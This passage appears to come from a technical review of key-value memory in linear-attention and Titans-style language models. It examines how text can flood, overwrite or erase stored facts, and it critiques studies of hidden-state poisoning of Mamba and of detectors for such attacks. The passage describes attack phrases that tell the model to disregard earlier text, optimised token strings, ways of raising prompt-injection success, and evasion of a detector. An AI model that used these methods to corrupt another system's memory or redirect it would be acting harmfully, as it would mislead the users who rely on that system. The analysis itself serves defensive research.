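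By contrast, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that about half of Qwen3-Next's linear-attention heads have states of nearly full rank, while the other half have low-rank states. Each head stays in the same group for prose, computer code and mathematical text, so the division seems to come from training rather than from the input.

The two papers define rank differently. Sun and colleagues count every singular value that is more than one ten-thousandth of the largest. If a state has one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1, its rank is 128 by their count, but its stable rank is 2.27. A head can therefore have full rank by their count even if one direction dominates its state.

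They also switched off each group of heads in turn. In the instruction-following version of the model, needle accuracy fell from 93.8% to 46.9% without the low-rank heads, but only to 90.6% without the high-rank ones. They describe the high-rank heads as largely redundant. But in the version trained for longer reasoning, removing the high-rank heads cut needle accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions and that the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% was a difference of one question.

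Low-rank heads are important for recall, but their rank alone doesn't show how long stored pairs will last. New text will degrade old pairs quickly if the rank is low because the keys crowd together, but old pairs will last longer if it is low because the heads ignore most tokens and write only a few important ones. A targeted overwrite depends on the dot product between the keys of two particular sentences, which can't be determined from rank either.

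### Accidental and deliberate collisions

The recall tests are good evidence that ordinary text can make a fixed-size memory confuse stored facts, particularly when several statements are worded alike. They do not measure how often an attacker would succeed, because the competing needles and facts come from templates or random choices and the scores are averages over them. An attacker needs only one text that works and, with open weights, can try many. If random texts displace a given fact 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 texts succeeds is 99.4%.

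These tests also count all wrong answers the same, which would be enough to measure flooding but not a targeted overwrite. The test by Schlag and colleagues with reassigned keys comes closest to measuring a targeted overwrite, because a later write is supposed to replace an earlier value. But it always treats the latest value as correct, so a model that learns to pass it learns to accept an attacker's later write as readily as a genuine correction. The test also supplies the right key each time, which skips the hardest part of an attack.

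Sun and colleagues used inputs they call adversarial, in which rare characters or common numbers repeat in a loop. The rank of the states fell and oscillated with the repetition. The researchers did not measure whether the model lost information from earlier input. A loop supplies few distinct keys, so the rank may have been low simply because little else was ever stored.

A test of an attack would have to place a known fact before the attacker's text, then ask the model for that fact and record the value it returns. It would also need harmless text of the same length and style as a control. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, DeltaNet answered wrongly in 69.6% of the cases with several needles and 4,000 tokens, even without an attacker.

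## Measurements on Titans-style and other trained memories

The calculations so far assume the memory is a single matrix. Titans instead stores key-value pairs in the weights of a small neural network, and adds momentum and forgetting to the delta rule. Some of the matrix results still hold exactly, some hold approximately, and some fail. Where they fail, we can rely only on measurements of trained models.

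### The Titans update

Let W stand for all the weights of the memory network and f(k) for its read-out under the key k. For each pair, Behrouz and colleagues define the recall error ℓ = ‖f(k) − v‖² and update the memory in two steps:

M ← ηM − θ∇ℓ

W ← (1 − α)W + M

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, and M is the momentum, a running total of recent changes. The step size is θ, η is the share of the earlier momentum that carries over, and α is the share of the old weights that the memory discards. The model computes θ, η and α from the current token.

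If the network is one matrix, the gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ. Without momentum or forgetting, the update is the delta rule with β = 2θ, and all the earlier results for that rule hold exactly if the model writes each token separately.

Momentum spreads a write over the tokens that follow it. With η fixed at 0.9, a gradient changes the weights by some amount at its own token, by 0.9 times that amount at the next, by 0.81 times at the one after, and so on. The total is ten times the initial change, and 90% of it has been applied after 22 tokens. Meanwhile, the memory computes the errors of the next tokens from weights that contain only part of the write.

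Forgetting in Titans works much like the decay gate in Gated DeltaNet, except that Titans computes the error before shrinking the weights. In a one-layer memory without momentum, a write leaves a fraction 1 − α − β of the old value stored under the same key. At β = 1 and α = 0.02, this is −2%, so the write subtracts slightly more than the full old value.

To allow parallel training, Titans computes its gradients in chunks, like the TTT layers discussed earlier. In a one-layer memory without momentum or forgetting, a chunk therefore moves the read-out under k by

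Σᵢ βᵢ(kᵢᵀk)(vᵢ − S₀kᵢ),

where S₀ is the state at the start of the chunk. Each write has the effect given by the interference formula, but its error ignores the other writes in the chunk. Suppose an empty memory receives the value v and then v′ under the same key, both at β = 1. If the writes are in different chunks, the memory returns v′. If they share a chunk, it returns v + v′, as an additive memory would, and it takes another write of v′ in a later chunk to remove v. A flood with orthonormal keys is just as destructive in chunks, because those writes don't affect one another's errors anyway.

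### Interference in a memory with several layers

For a deeper network, let J(k) be the matrix of derivatives of the read-out f(k) with respect to the weights. It has one row for each entry of the value and one column for each weight. A gradient step on the pair (k′, v′) changes the weights by βJ(k′)ᵀ(v′ − f(k′)). For a small step, the read-out under k then moves by approximately

β J(k)J(k′)ᵀ(v′ − f(k′)).

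This is the earlier interference formula with the dot product k′ᵀk replaced by the neural tangent kernel J(k)J(k′)ᵀ, the overlap between the two inputs' gradients. In a one-layer memory, this kernel equals k′ᵀk times the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

In a two-layer memory, f(k) = W₂h(k), where h(k) = σ(W₁k) is the vector of hidden values and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The overlap is

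J(k)J(k′)ᵀ = (h(k)ᵀh(k′)) I + (kᵀk′) W₂DD′W₂ᵀ,

where D and D′ are diagonal matrices containing the slopes of σ at the two inputs. The part with h(k)ᵀh(k′) comes from the change to the output layer W₂. The other part comes from the change to W₁, and only hidden units that respond to both keys contribute to it.

For example, let W₁ = [1 1; 1 −1], let σ be ReLU and let W₂ start at zero. The orthogonal keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose dot product is 1. Writing v′ under (0, 1) at β = 1 therefore makes the memory return v′ for both keys. In a matrix memory, the same write would not change the output for (1, 0).

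A network can also separate keys that almost collide in a matrix memory. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.96, but if W₁ = [1 −1; −1 1], their hidden vectors are (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0). These are orthogonal, so a write under one key doesn't change what the memory returns for the other. But the hidden values are so small that a write at β = 1 stores only 4% of the new value, so the network learns more slowly.

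In a deep memory, two inputs collide when they have nearly the same gradients. Identical keys always collide, because the network receives the same input both times. For any other keys, the overlap depends on the current weights, so two sentences may collide at one point in a document and not at another. An attacker could compute the overlap for an open-weights model by running it on the preceding text, but momentum and any gradient clipping would also affect how much of the write reaches the memory and when.

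An attacker may not need a key close to the victim's. In a wide ReLU layer with random weights, two orthogonal keys have hidden vectors with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. Suppose only the output layer changes, the hidden vectors have length 1 and β = 1. By the earlier calculation for keys with equal overlaps, writing one value under four keys, all orthogonal to each other and to the victim's key, would outweigh the victim's value. Trained weights are not random, so the actual number of writes needed could be higher or lower.

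Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, prove that if the final layer is linear and has no bias, a write with any step size adds one outer product to that layer, with the hidden vector h(k′) as its key. A later query reads it through the dot product of h(k′) with the query's hidden vector, which the model computes with the updated lower layers.

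If the model updates only the output layer, the hidden vectors stay fixed. With plain gradient steps on the squared error, the memory is then an ordinary delta-rule matrix with the hidden vectors as keys, and the matrix results apply exactly. Liu and colleagues tried updating only the output layer in LaCT, whose memory network has three weight matrices. Perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93, so updating the lower layers had brought no benefit there.

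| Result for a matrix memory | One layer with momentum and forgetting | Two or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall of arbitrary values for at most d_k pairs | Holds | The limit depends on the number of weights |
| Limit from the number of bits | Holds if the count includes the momentum | Holds if the count includes the momentum |
| The effect of a write is proportional to k′ᵀk | Holds for each gradient, which momentum then repeats | Gradient overlap replaces k′ᵀk, for small steps |
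| A write does not affect orthogonal keys | Holds for the new gradient, but forgetting and earlier momentum still change their read-outs | Fails |

### What the theorem on deep memories counts

In *ATLAS*, Behrouz and colleagues state a capacity theorem for memories with two or more layers. According to their Theorem 1, such a network can store at least on the order of d_k d_v pairs with linearly independent keys, and at most on the order of

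d_k d_v Σᵢ (minⱼ≥ᵢ dⱼ) dᵢ₊₁,

where dⱼ is the width of layer j. They conclude that depth increases capacity, and that the advantage grows with the number of layers.

The theorem can't be right as stated. A 128-dimensional space contains at most 128 linearly independent keys, so no memory can store 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs with such keys. Even the proof limits the number of pairs to d_k. The proof also assumes that all the keys fall in a region where the ReLU network acts as a single linear map plus a constant, which removes the benefit of the nonlinearity, and it does not derive the lower bound.

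Counting equations, as for the matrix, gives a more useful limit. Recalling n arbitrary values exactly means matching n × d_v numbers, so a network with P weights can do this for at most P/d_v pairs. A two-layer memory with 512 hidden units and keys and values of length 128 has 131,072 weights, so its limit is 1,024 pairs. Both the limit and the number of weights are eight times those of a 128 × 128 matrix. For the same network, the theorem's upper expression gives at least 268 million pairs if its unstated constant is 1. Counting bits, with 16-bit weights and the vocabulary and accuracy used earlier, gives a limit of about 141,000 pairs.

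All these figures count pairs that some setting of the weights could represent. Titans has to reach its weights with one gradient step per token, and later steps disturb what earlier ones stored. For the same reason, a matrix memory with a threshold of over a thousand pairs kept each pair for only a few hundred writes. *ATLAS* also describes experiments in which small networks update their weights on a stream of input-output pairs. These experiments measure the error on the current pair, so they show how well a network learns the rule that connects inputs to outputs, not how long it can recall an old pair.

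### Published recall scores

Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on needle-in-a-haystack tasks with texts up to four times as long as the training texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the version they label N, which has one needle per text.

| Model | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, memory only | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.4 | 80.2 |
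| Titans, memory and attention (MAC) | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| TTT | 60.2 | 36.6 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| DeltaNet | 47.2 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 |

The row for the memory on its own is the most relevant, because attention can compensate for a pair that the memory has lost. The memory alone still answers four out of five questions correctly after 16,000 tokens, which is far more writes than the lifetime estimated earlier for a matrix with constant β. Like the trained models in the earlier needle tests, it probably writes the needle strongly and the filler weakly.

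The gap to DeltaNet may depend partly on how well each model was trained. Oh and colleagues' larger DeltaNet found 80.6% of single needles at about 4,000 tokens. The DeltaNet here found 15.4%, and the models here had at most 760 million parameters and 30 billion tokens of training.

Behrouz and colleagues credit the advantage to momentum, forgetting and the deep network. They also removed these parts one at a time and measured accuracy on BABILong, a test that requires reasoning over facts scattered through a long text:

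| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% |
| A single matrix instead of the deep network | 85.3% |
| No forgetting | 85.6% |
| No momentum | 87.1% |
| No convolution over neighbouring tokens | 90.3% |

Depth therefore helps about as much as forgetting does. A matrix memory that keeps the other features still performs well, so the matrix calculations remain a reasonable starting point for Titans.

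Titans' lead shrinks when the text contains many competing facts. *ATLAS* (Behrouz et al.) reports average accuracies of 42.3% for Titans, 40.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 53.6% for a transformer on six tasks that require finding information in documents. On one of these tasks, FDA, Titans scored 37.3% and the transformer 72.5%. Titans did better on a synthetic test called fuzzy in-context recall, scoring 49.7% against 32.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 48.2% for the transformer.

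The memory has a limit even with attention. The MAC version of Titans kept pace with ATLAS on BABILong up to a million tokens, but its accuracy fell at ten million, while ATLAS stayed above 80%. None of these tests included a later statement that contradicted the needle, so they do not measure how easily Titans replaces a stored value.

### Tests outside Google

All the scores above come from Google researchers, who published Titans without code. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model from its description, which they had to interpret where it allowed several readings. Their models were small and processed sequences of at most 512 tokens, typically in chunks of 32 to 128.

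The memory helped in each comparison with attention alone, but did not always make up for the loss from chunking. In a test of predicting masked words in news articles, accuracy was 5.5% with the memory and 5.2% without it, compared with 5.6% for a standard model that read the whole sequence at once. In a film recommendation test, Di Nepi and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The memory raised this from 0.34 to 0.44, close to the standard model's 0.45.

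They also froze everything except the memory's weights, which kept updating on news text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer matched the changing memory, or that stored items interfered with each other. The result casts doubt on whether such a memory improves simply by reading more. But the test measured general word prediction, and a memory could fail to improve at that while still storing a detail such as a door code from the current text.

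In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested recall directly by storing 10, 25 or 50 facts in the MAC version of Titans with an embedding dimension of 128.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | 100% |
| Free recall | 0–40% |
| Forced choice | 45–85% |

They conclude that interference disrupts retrieval even when the memory has stored the facts successfully, but the figures don't establish this. The 100% refers to the training loss, which converged fully. If that loss is the memory's recall error, the memory returns the right value for every stored key, so interference isn't causing errors at those keys. The errors would then come from queries that don't match the keys, or from the layers that turn the memory's output into an answer.

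Capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since even a matrix with keys of length 128 can hold 50 pairs exactly if the keys are linearly independent. The short description of the test doesn't give the number of options in the forced choice. With two options, 45% would be no better than guessing, but with ten it would be well above chance. The test does show that the model can answer incorrectly even when recall error inside the memory is low. An attacker who overwrites a pair has a similar problem, because the altered read-out still has to affect the model's answer.

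### How much released TTT models correct their memories

Hu examined the memories of three TTT models in more detail than has been done for any released Titans model. Two of the TTT models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, use a matrix as memory, and the third uses a small network. Their update differs from the plain delta rule because they normalise the read-out before computing the error.

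This normalisation, called LayerNorm, shifts and scales the read-out so that its entries have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. At the start of training, all gains are 1 and all biases are 0, so the normalised read-out y always has almost the same length. The squared error ‖y − v‖² is then a constant minus 2yᵀv, and lowering it only means pointing y towards v. The update therefore no longer explicitly subtracts the old read-out, as the delta rule does.

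Training brings part of this term back by making the gains unequal. When Hu removed the term from the gradient, the removed part was on average 25% to 32% as long as the full gradient. Removing the term does not make the memory additive, because the normalisation still adjusts the gradient to the direction and size of the current read-out, so the update depends on what the memory holds.

Hu then changed the updates in the two matrix models while they processed about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, and measured how well the models predicted the text.

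| Change to the updates | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, length of each gradient restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| All updates frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Direction of updates reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Freezing the memory more than quadrupled perplexity, so these models depend heavily on what they store while reading. Removing the prediction term raised perplexity by only 2.8–2.9%, even after Hu restored each gradient's length. The increase was small or negative at the start of each 2,048-token window and generally larger towards the end. Old values that the memory failed to clear could produce this pattern, but Hu did not test for them.

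A small average effect on a novel is also weak evidence about attacks. Explicit correction matters most when a text gives a new value for an old key, which most tokens in a novel probably don't do. The correction term might be unimportant for ordinary prediction but still determine whether an attacker's statement replaces the victim's.

The step sizes mentioned earlier are small, with medians between about 0.001 and 0.04 in the layers of the two matrix models. At these step sizes, a plain delta rule would need between 17 and about 550 writes to halve an old value. Hu warns against reading the step sizes as revision times, because normalisation, chunking and keys that change with context also affect how quickly a value is replaced. Measuring revision would require a text that states a fact and then changes it, followed by a question about that fact.

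### The dispute over whether these layers memorise

Liu and colleagues, who studied LaCT and an image model called ViTTT, reject the idea that TTT layers store and retrieve key-value pairs. When they gave trained models extra gradient steps per token, the memory's error fell but performance got worse. Plots from a version of LaCT that generates views of a scene showed queries and keys in separate clusters. Replacing the queries with the keys hardly affected results, and the perplexity of LaCT's language model changed only from 16.43 to 16.18.

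In one experiment, they trained the models from scratch with the updates reversed, so that every write increased the memory's error. LaCT reached a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than with the original updates. They conclude that the layers are a learned form of linear attention that mixes features, and that the surrounding network adapts to the reversed sign.

Hu's reply concerns this last experiment. LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product of read-out and value as their error, so their writes are additive. Reversing the update stores −v instead of v. If the output layer starts with the opposite sign and the next part of the model also flips its sign, the output is identical. Hu proves this for a memory of any depth with a linear, bias-free final layer. A model that stores −v and flips the sign when reading has still stored the value, so equal performance after retraining can't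 show that there is no memory.

The proof does not cover a sign change in a finished model, which can no longer adapt. That is why reversing the updates was so destructive in the *War and Peace* test. The symmetry also requires the dot-product error. With a squared error, each reversed update increases the difference between the read-out and the value. A small classifier that Hu trained with squared error still learned something with reversed updates, but it reached only 70.4% accuracy, compared with 79.5% with normal updates.

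Hu does not address the other findings, but they are weaker evidence against retrieval than they seem. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the harm from extra steps to a mismatch with training. With a dot-product error, extra steps can also lower the error by making the read-out vector longer instead of more accurate, although LaCT limits this by normalising its weights. Separate clusters of queries and keys do not rule out retrieval. In a matrix memory, adding the same vector to every query shifts the whole cluster but only adds a constant vector to every read-out. A model that uses keys as queries can still look up what it stored under similar keys.

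Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Linear attention is a key-value memory in the sense used here, so a TTT layer can be linear attention and still store key-value pairs. The equivalence suggests that an attacker should look at the hidden vectors the layer compares, because the raw keys and queries may be poor guides to which entries overlap.

The equivalence is even less damaging for Titans. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to cover it, though they left experiments on it to future work. The algebra does apply to a memory whose output layer is linear and has no bias. But Titans uses the squared error, so it can subtract an old value as DeltaNet does, whereas LaCT and ViTTT cannot because their writes are additive.

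## Attacks measured on recurrent language models

The measurements on Titans and TTT layers did not include an attacker. The closest experiments with one used Mamba, a recurrent model whose state fades at a rate set by each incoming token. Short phrases lowered its accuracy on questions about earlier text, but by less than the headline claims suggest. It is unclear whether the phrases erased the memory or caused the errors in some other way.

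### How a few tokens could erase a state

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, describe an attack on the decay gate. For each token, a Mamba layer does the following:

1. It computes a positive step size Δ from the token's vector x.
2. It turns Δ into a decay factor exp(Δa) for each entry of the state, where a is a learned negative number. The larger Δ is, the closer the factor is to 0.
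3. It multiplies the old state by these factors.
4. It adds the new input.

The third step shrinks the old state regardless of which keys its contents were stored under. If each of L tokens has a decay factor of at most ρ, at most ρᴸ of the old state remains. With ρ = 0.3, at most about six millionths of it remains after ten tokens.

The attack also has to add something new. In Mamba-2, each head multiplies its whole state by a single factor, so the old contents keep their relative strengths and only become fainter. They are lost when new input drowns them out. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore let the last token make the largest contribution available, of length m. It outweighs what is left of the old state h once

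L > ln(‖h‖/m) / (−ln ρ).

If the old state is 100 times as long as the new contribution and ρ = 0.5, seven tokens are enough. The formula does not include the key length or the number of stored pairs, so the attack is neither flooding nor a key collision. It could need far fewer tokens than the 128 writes that clear a delta-rule memory with keys of length 128.

The proof does not show that real phrases work this fast. Mamba's decay factors are always below 1, so any text satisfies the condition for some ρ. With ρ = 0.999, the same example takes about 4,600 tokens, which is ordinary forgetting. In Mamba-2, an attacker also needs strong decay in many heads at once.

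Le Mercier and colleagues searched for fast-acting text by building six-token strings, trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. They compared the state after an informative text plus the string with the state after the string alone. In Mamba's first layer, the best string gave a cosine similarity of 0.997 between the two states. If what remains of the informative text is perpendicular to the string's contribution, it is only about 8% as long. So six tokens can nearly erase earlier text from the first layer's state, although this string is nonsense and the model has 63 more layers.

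### What ordinary phrases did to Mamba

The main experiment used readable phrases instead. Some are instructions to disregard the preceding text, some are false reports of an error or a deletion, and some are worded as if the model had already answered.

The RoBench-25 benchmark contains 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2025, each with two true-or-false questions. The model reads a target abstract, then a phrase, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and then the questions. Some prompts also open with a warning to ignore any instruction to forget, or close with a reminder that names the target abstract. The published scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, so Mamba's average of 0.229 without a phrase means an accuracy of 61.5%. The table shows accuracies with six unrelated abstracts.

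| Model | No phrase | Seven readable phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 61.5% | 53–60% |
| Pythia, a transformer of the same size | about 51% | about 50–55% |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 55.8% | 53–63% |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion | 99.7% | 99.6–100% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 30 billion | 94.6% | 84–100% |

Five of the phrases lowered Mamba's score by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2. Each Mamba figure is based on 960 answers, so chance alone would typically shift it by about 1.6 points. The larger drops are probably real, though the 960 answers come from only 240 questions, each asked in four prompt formats.

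Le Mercier and colleagues report that Mamba lost 71% of its skill score on average when the prompt included the reminder. Their table gives about 54%, and part of that loss comes from a scoring error. For one phrase, the code cut the first letter off every answer, turning "True" into "rue", and marked them all wrong. The table still shows a score of zero for this phrase, but the corrected accuracy is 59.7%. After correction, the average loss across all four prompt formats is about 46% of the skill score, or five percentage points of accuracy.

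Pythia scored barely better than guessing before the attack, so its score could hardly fall, and its result is not evidence that transformers resist the attack. Three instruction-tuned transformers with 3 to 70 billion parameters are a better comparison, and the phrases did not affect them. But the phrases did not affect Jamba either, although seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. Its attention layers may have recovered information that the Mamba layers lost. Nemotron's score fell by about ten points with one phrase and did not fall with the other six.

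The warning and the reminder gave little protection. Under the five harmful phrases, Mamba averaged 52.5% with neither, 56.7% with the reminder alone, and about 55% with the warning, with or without the reminder. The reminder gave only the abstract's title. The earlier calculations support restating the fact itself, which would write it to memory again.

In later searches, Gemini, Google's language model, proposed many more phrases based on the scores of earlier ones. Of 95 phrases tested on Mamba-2, 37 brought accuracy below 50%. The strongest lowered it by only about ten points, from 55.8% to about 46%, though Le Mercier and colleagues call the result a total collapse. Measuring the loss on the same questions used to pick the worst of many phrases also exaggerates it.

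### Jamba's reported collapse

In the same paper, Le Mercier and colleagues found a 12-token string that reduced Mamba, Jamba and Pythia to a score of zero. They found it with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The string contains a special token that marks the end of a text. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. This string is the only evidence for the claim in the abstract that Jamba collapses under some phrases while pure transformers do not. Pythia is a pure transformer, so the contrast holds only for the three instruction-tuned ones.

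The scoring error may also explain the result for Jamba. The faulty code removed special tokens from the decoded text, then skipped as many characters as the original prompt contained. A special token in the prompt would therefore make it skip the start of the answer. Le Mercier and colleagues now attribute Mamba's zero score when the end marker was used alone to this error, but they report no recheck of Jamba's collapse. The Llama models may have been unaffected because they use a different end marker. Until someone repeats the test with correct scoring, Jamba's collapse is poor evidence that a short text can erase a hybrid's memory.

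Le Mercier and colleagues rely more on a test of prompt injection, where a text contains instructions meant to divert the model from its user's task. They compared a plain injected instruction with one preceded by a phrase similar to those above. Adding the phrase raised the injection's success rate from 49.0% to 74.3% for Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% for one with 70 billion. The test measures whether the model obeys the injected instruction, not whether it has forgotten anything. Since similar phrases left Jamba's recall almost perfect, they probably made the instruction more persuasive rather than erasing the original task.

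### Whether decay caused the losses

Mamba processes the abstract before the phrase, so the attack cannot change its state until Mamba reaches the phrase. Decay is one possible cause of the damage, but the model may also retain the information and fail to use it.

Several results suggest that decay in the first layer is not the main cause of the drop in recall. Most strings from the genetic algorithm erased the first layer's state more thoroughly than the earlier six-token strings, yet they harmed recall less than the readable phrases did. The meaning of the phrases also mattered little. In a later search on Mamba, the most harmful phrase was a false answer stating that the model had deleted the preceding content, which lowered recall by 7.5 points. A version stating that the model had kept the content still lowered it by 5.4 points. Text that looks like a finished answer may lead a model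 not trained as an assistant, such as Mamba, to continue in the wrong way.

Le Mercier and colleagues place the damage in layers 28 to 37, where the phrases increase the length of the output vectors. In layer 29, this length had a correlation of −0.97 with the benchmark score. But the calculation included the phrase with the false score of zero, which produced the longest vectors even though it did almost no harm. Replacing the zero with the corrected average score weakens the correlation to about −0.5.

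### Forgetting without a full memory

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, show that Mamba-2 can fail to recall a fact even when its memory has ample room. They gave two models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up, followed by a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to keep only one ten-digit number, about 33 bits. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew, even though each layer's state in the larger model holds 1,048,576 values.

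Adding one word to mark the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values for the ten digits from the run with the marker into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked run, and copying in the opposite direction removed the marker's benefit. Multiplying the original gate values by a suitable constant brought accuracy close to 100%, while reducing them brought it close to zero.

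The gates open too late because the model needs several layers to identify which entry matters. Without the marker, it takes nearly ten layers before the token's vector clearly shows that an entry matches the name, and several more before that information reaches the gates. By then, some of the layers that matter for storage have already written the digits too weakly.

A recall failure may therefore mean that the model never stored the fact properly, rather than that the state was full or later text erased the fact. This may partly explain why Mamba has low accuracy on RoBench-25 even without an attack. To separate these causes, Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the target information directly from the state. Applying the same method before and after an attack phrase would show whether the phrase had erased anything.

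The experiment also suggests a different attack. If one nearby word can make the model store an entry more strongly, an attacker might add such a word to a false statement. In a delta-rule model, the attacker would try to raise the write strength β.

### Detecting the phrases

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a detector that runs a document through Mamba. A set of decision trees then uses the layer outputs at each token to classify that token as part of an attack or not. The detector works separately from the model it protects, so it could also screen text for a DeltaNet or a transformer.

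They trained and tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in an original version, a version with one or two attack phrases, and a version with harmless phrases in the same places. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks the detector finds).

| Phrases in the test | F1 for documents | F1 for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in training | 99.3% | 95.9% |
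| Structurally different from those in training | 91.6% on average, 82.2% in the worst group | 79.2% on average |

In the worst group, about 18% of the alarms were false, even though a third of the test documents contained an attack. If only one résumé in a hundred contained an attack, about one in twelve of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review of flagged documents, partly because the detector tends to react to harmless features such as semicolons and the pronoun "I".

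The CLASP test covers only résumés and 15 hand-written phrases, and none of the attackers knew about the detector. The phrases include a false spam warning and the special end marker, the two kinds of text whose apparent effect on Mamba came from the scoring error. CLASP is therefore good evidence that software can recognise suspicious wording from Mamba's internal response, but weaker evidence that the software detects memory loss.

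*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the decay factors. For each token and layer, the detector measures the largest factor, called the spectral radius in this setting. If it is close to zero, the layer is discarding nearly everything. A version that combines measurements from all 24 layers of a 130-million-parameter Mamba reached an F1 of 0.961, which fell to 0.842 against an attacker who imitated normal measurements. A version using one layer reached only 0.619 and flagged 67% of harmless texts. Half of the test texts were attacks, so flagging every text would have scored 0.667.

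These results need independent confirmation. Bonetto reports that the 130-million-parameter model solved 61.3% of school mathematics problems and 48% of programming tasks before the attack, but models of this size and age normally solve almost none. An experiment with the same protocol as the main detection test used Wikipedia text as harmless inputs and shuffled words as attacks. The average spectral radius was 0.9086 for the Wikipedia text and 0.9090 for the shuffled words, so these attacks did not collapse the memory, and the detector may have learned to recognise scrambled text.

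Bonetto also states a theorem that, for any detector that sees only a model's output, some input passes the detector while pushing the spectral radius below a critical value. As stated, the theorem is false, because no input passes a detector that rejects every text. The proof also assumes that a search over inputs will succeed, which a finite vocabulary does not guarantee. The concern is still reasonable, because a model that has lost a fact can keep writing fluently until someone asks about that fact.

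By a companion theorem, SpectralGuard detects every serious attack if each one lowers the spectral radius enough. Bonetto acknowledges that this assumption is unproven. The assumption would fail for a targeted overwrite in a delta-rule memory, because the overwrite replaces one value without any decay.

### What carries over to delta-rule and Titans memories

A short search found no published attack on DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, TTT layers or Titans, but it did find attacks on other kinds of memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests attacks that plant harmful text in the memory systems AI agents use to store information outside the model and retrieve it for later tasks. *BadEngram* (2026) hides a backdoor in a model's built-in memory table, but the attacker must be able to change the model's stored parameters, not just its input.

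Whether the decay attack could work on a memory depends on its update rule:

| Memory | Can a token shrink the whole state? | Can a write remove the old value under its key? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | Yes | No |
| DeltaNet | No | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention | Yes | Yes |
| Titans | Yes | Yes, exactly only in simple cases |

The equations in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) show that plain DeltaNet has no decay gate. Each token affects only one direction of each head's state, so a six-token phrase leaves at least 122 of 128 directions unchanged. An attacker would need matching keys or many writes.

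*A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as a combination of the delta rule and Mamba-2's input-dependent gating. The part of the old state S that survives one token is αS(I − βkkᵀ). For β between 0 and 1 and keys of length 1, the factor in brackets never lengthens a row of S, so at most a fraction α of the state remains. The proof for Mamba therefore also applies to Gated DeltaNet. If a phrase sets α to 0.5 for six tokens, less than 2% of that head's old state survives. Researchers with access to the weights could check whether such phrases exist by running candidate texts and multiplying the resulting values of α.

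Titans has a similar weakness, because its forgetting gate also depends on the current token. Depth could make this worse. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, halving every weight halves the signal at each layer, which reduces the read-out to a quarter. Momentum complicates the attack, because earlier writes keep changing the weights while the gate shrinks them.

The measured accuracies and particular phrases do not apply to other models, because they depend on each model's training and vocabulary. The large Qwen and Kimi models may be better protected than Jamba because about a quarter of their layers use attention, compared with an eighth of Jamba's.

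None of the Mamba experiments tested a targeted overwrite, in which the model is made to return a value chosen by the attacker. RoBench-25 measures only whether a model can still answer questions about an earlier text. A targeted overwrite could be an ordinary-looking false statement, without the suspicious wording that CLASP learned to recognise.

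## Comparisons of designs that protect stored pairs

If detectors miss a plainly worded false statement, the memory has to resist it. Researchers have changed the delta rule, enlarged the state and added exact stores, mostly to improve recall in long texts. Their comparisons measure recall without an attacker, so the conclusions below about flooding and targeted overwrites are inferences from the update rules.

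### Separate gates for erasing and writing

Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces the single write strength β with an erase gate b, which has one number for each entry of the key, and a write gate w, which has one for each entry of the value. After the usual decay, the state S becomes

S + (w ⊙ v − S(b ⊙ k))kᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If every entry of both gates equals β, this is Kimi Delta Attention. With b at 0 and w at 1, the write is additive. With b at 1 and w at 0, it deletes the value under k and puts nothing in its place.

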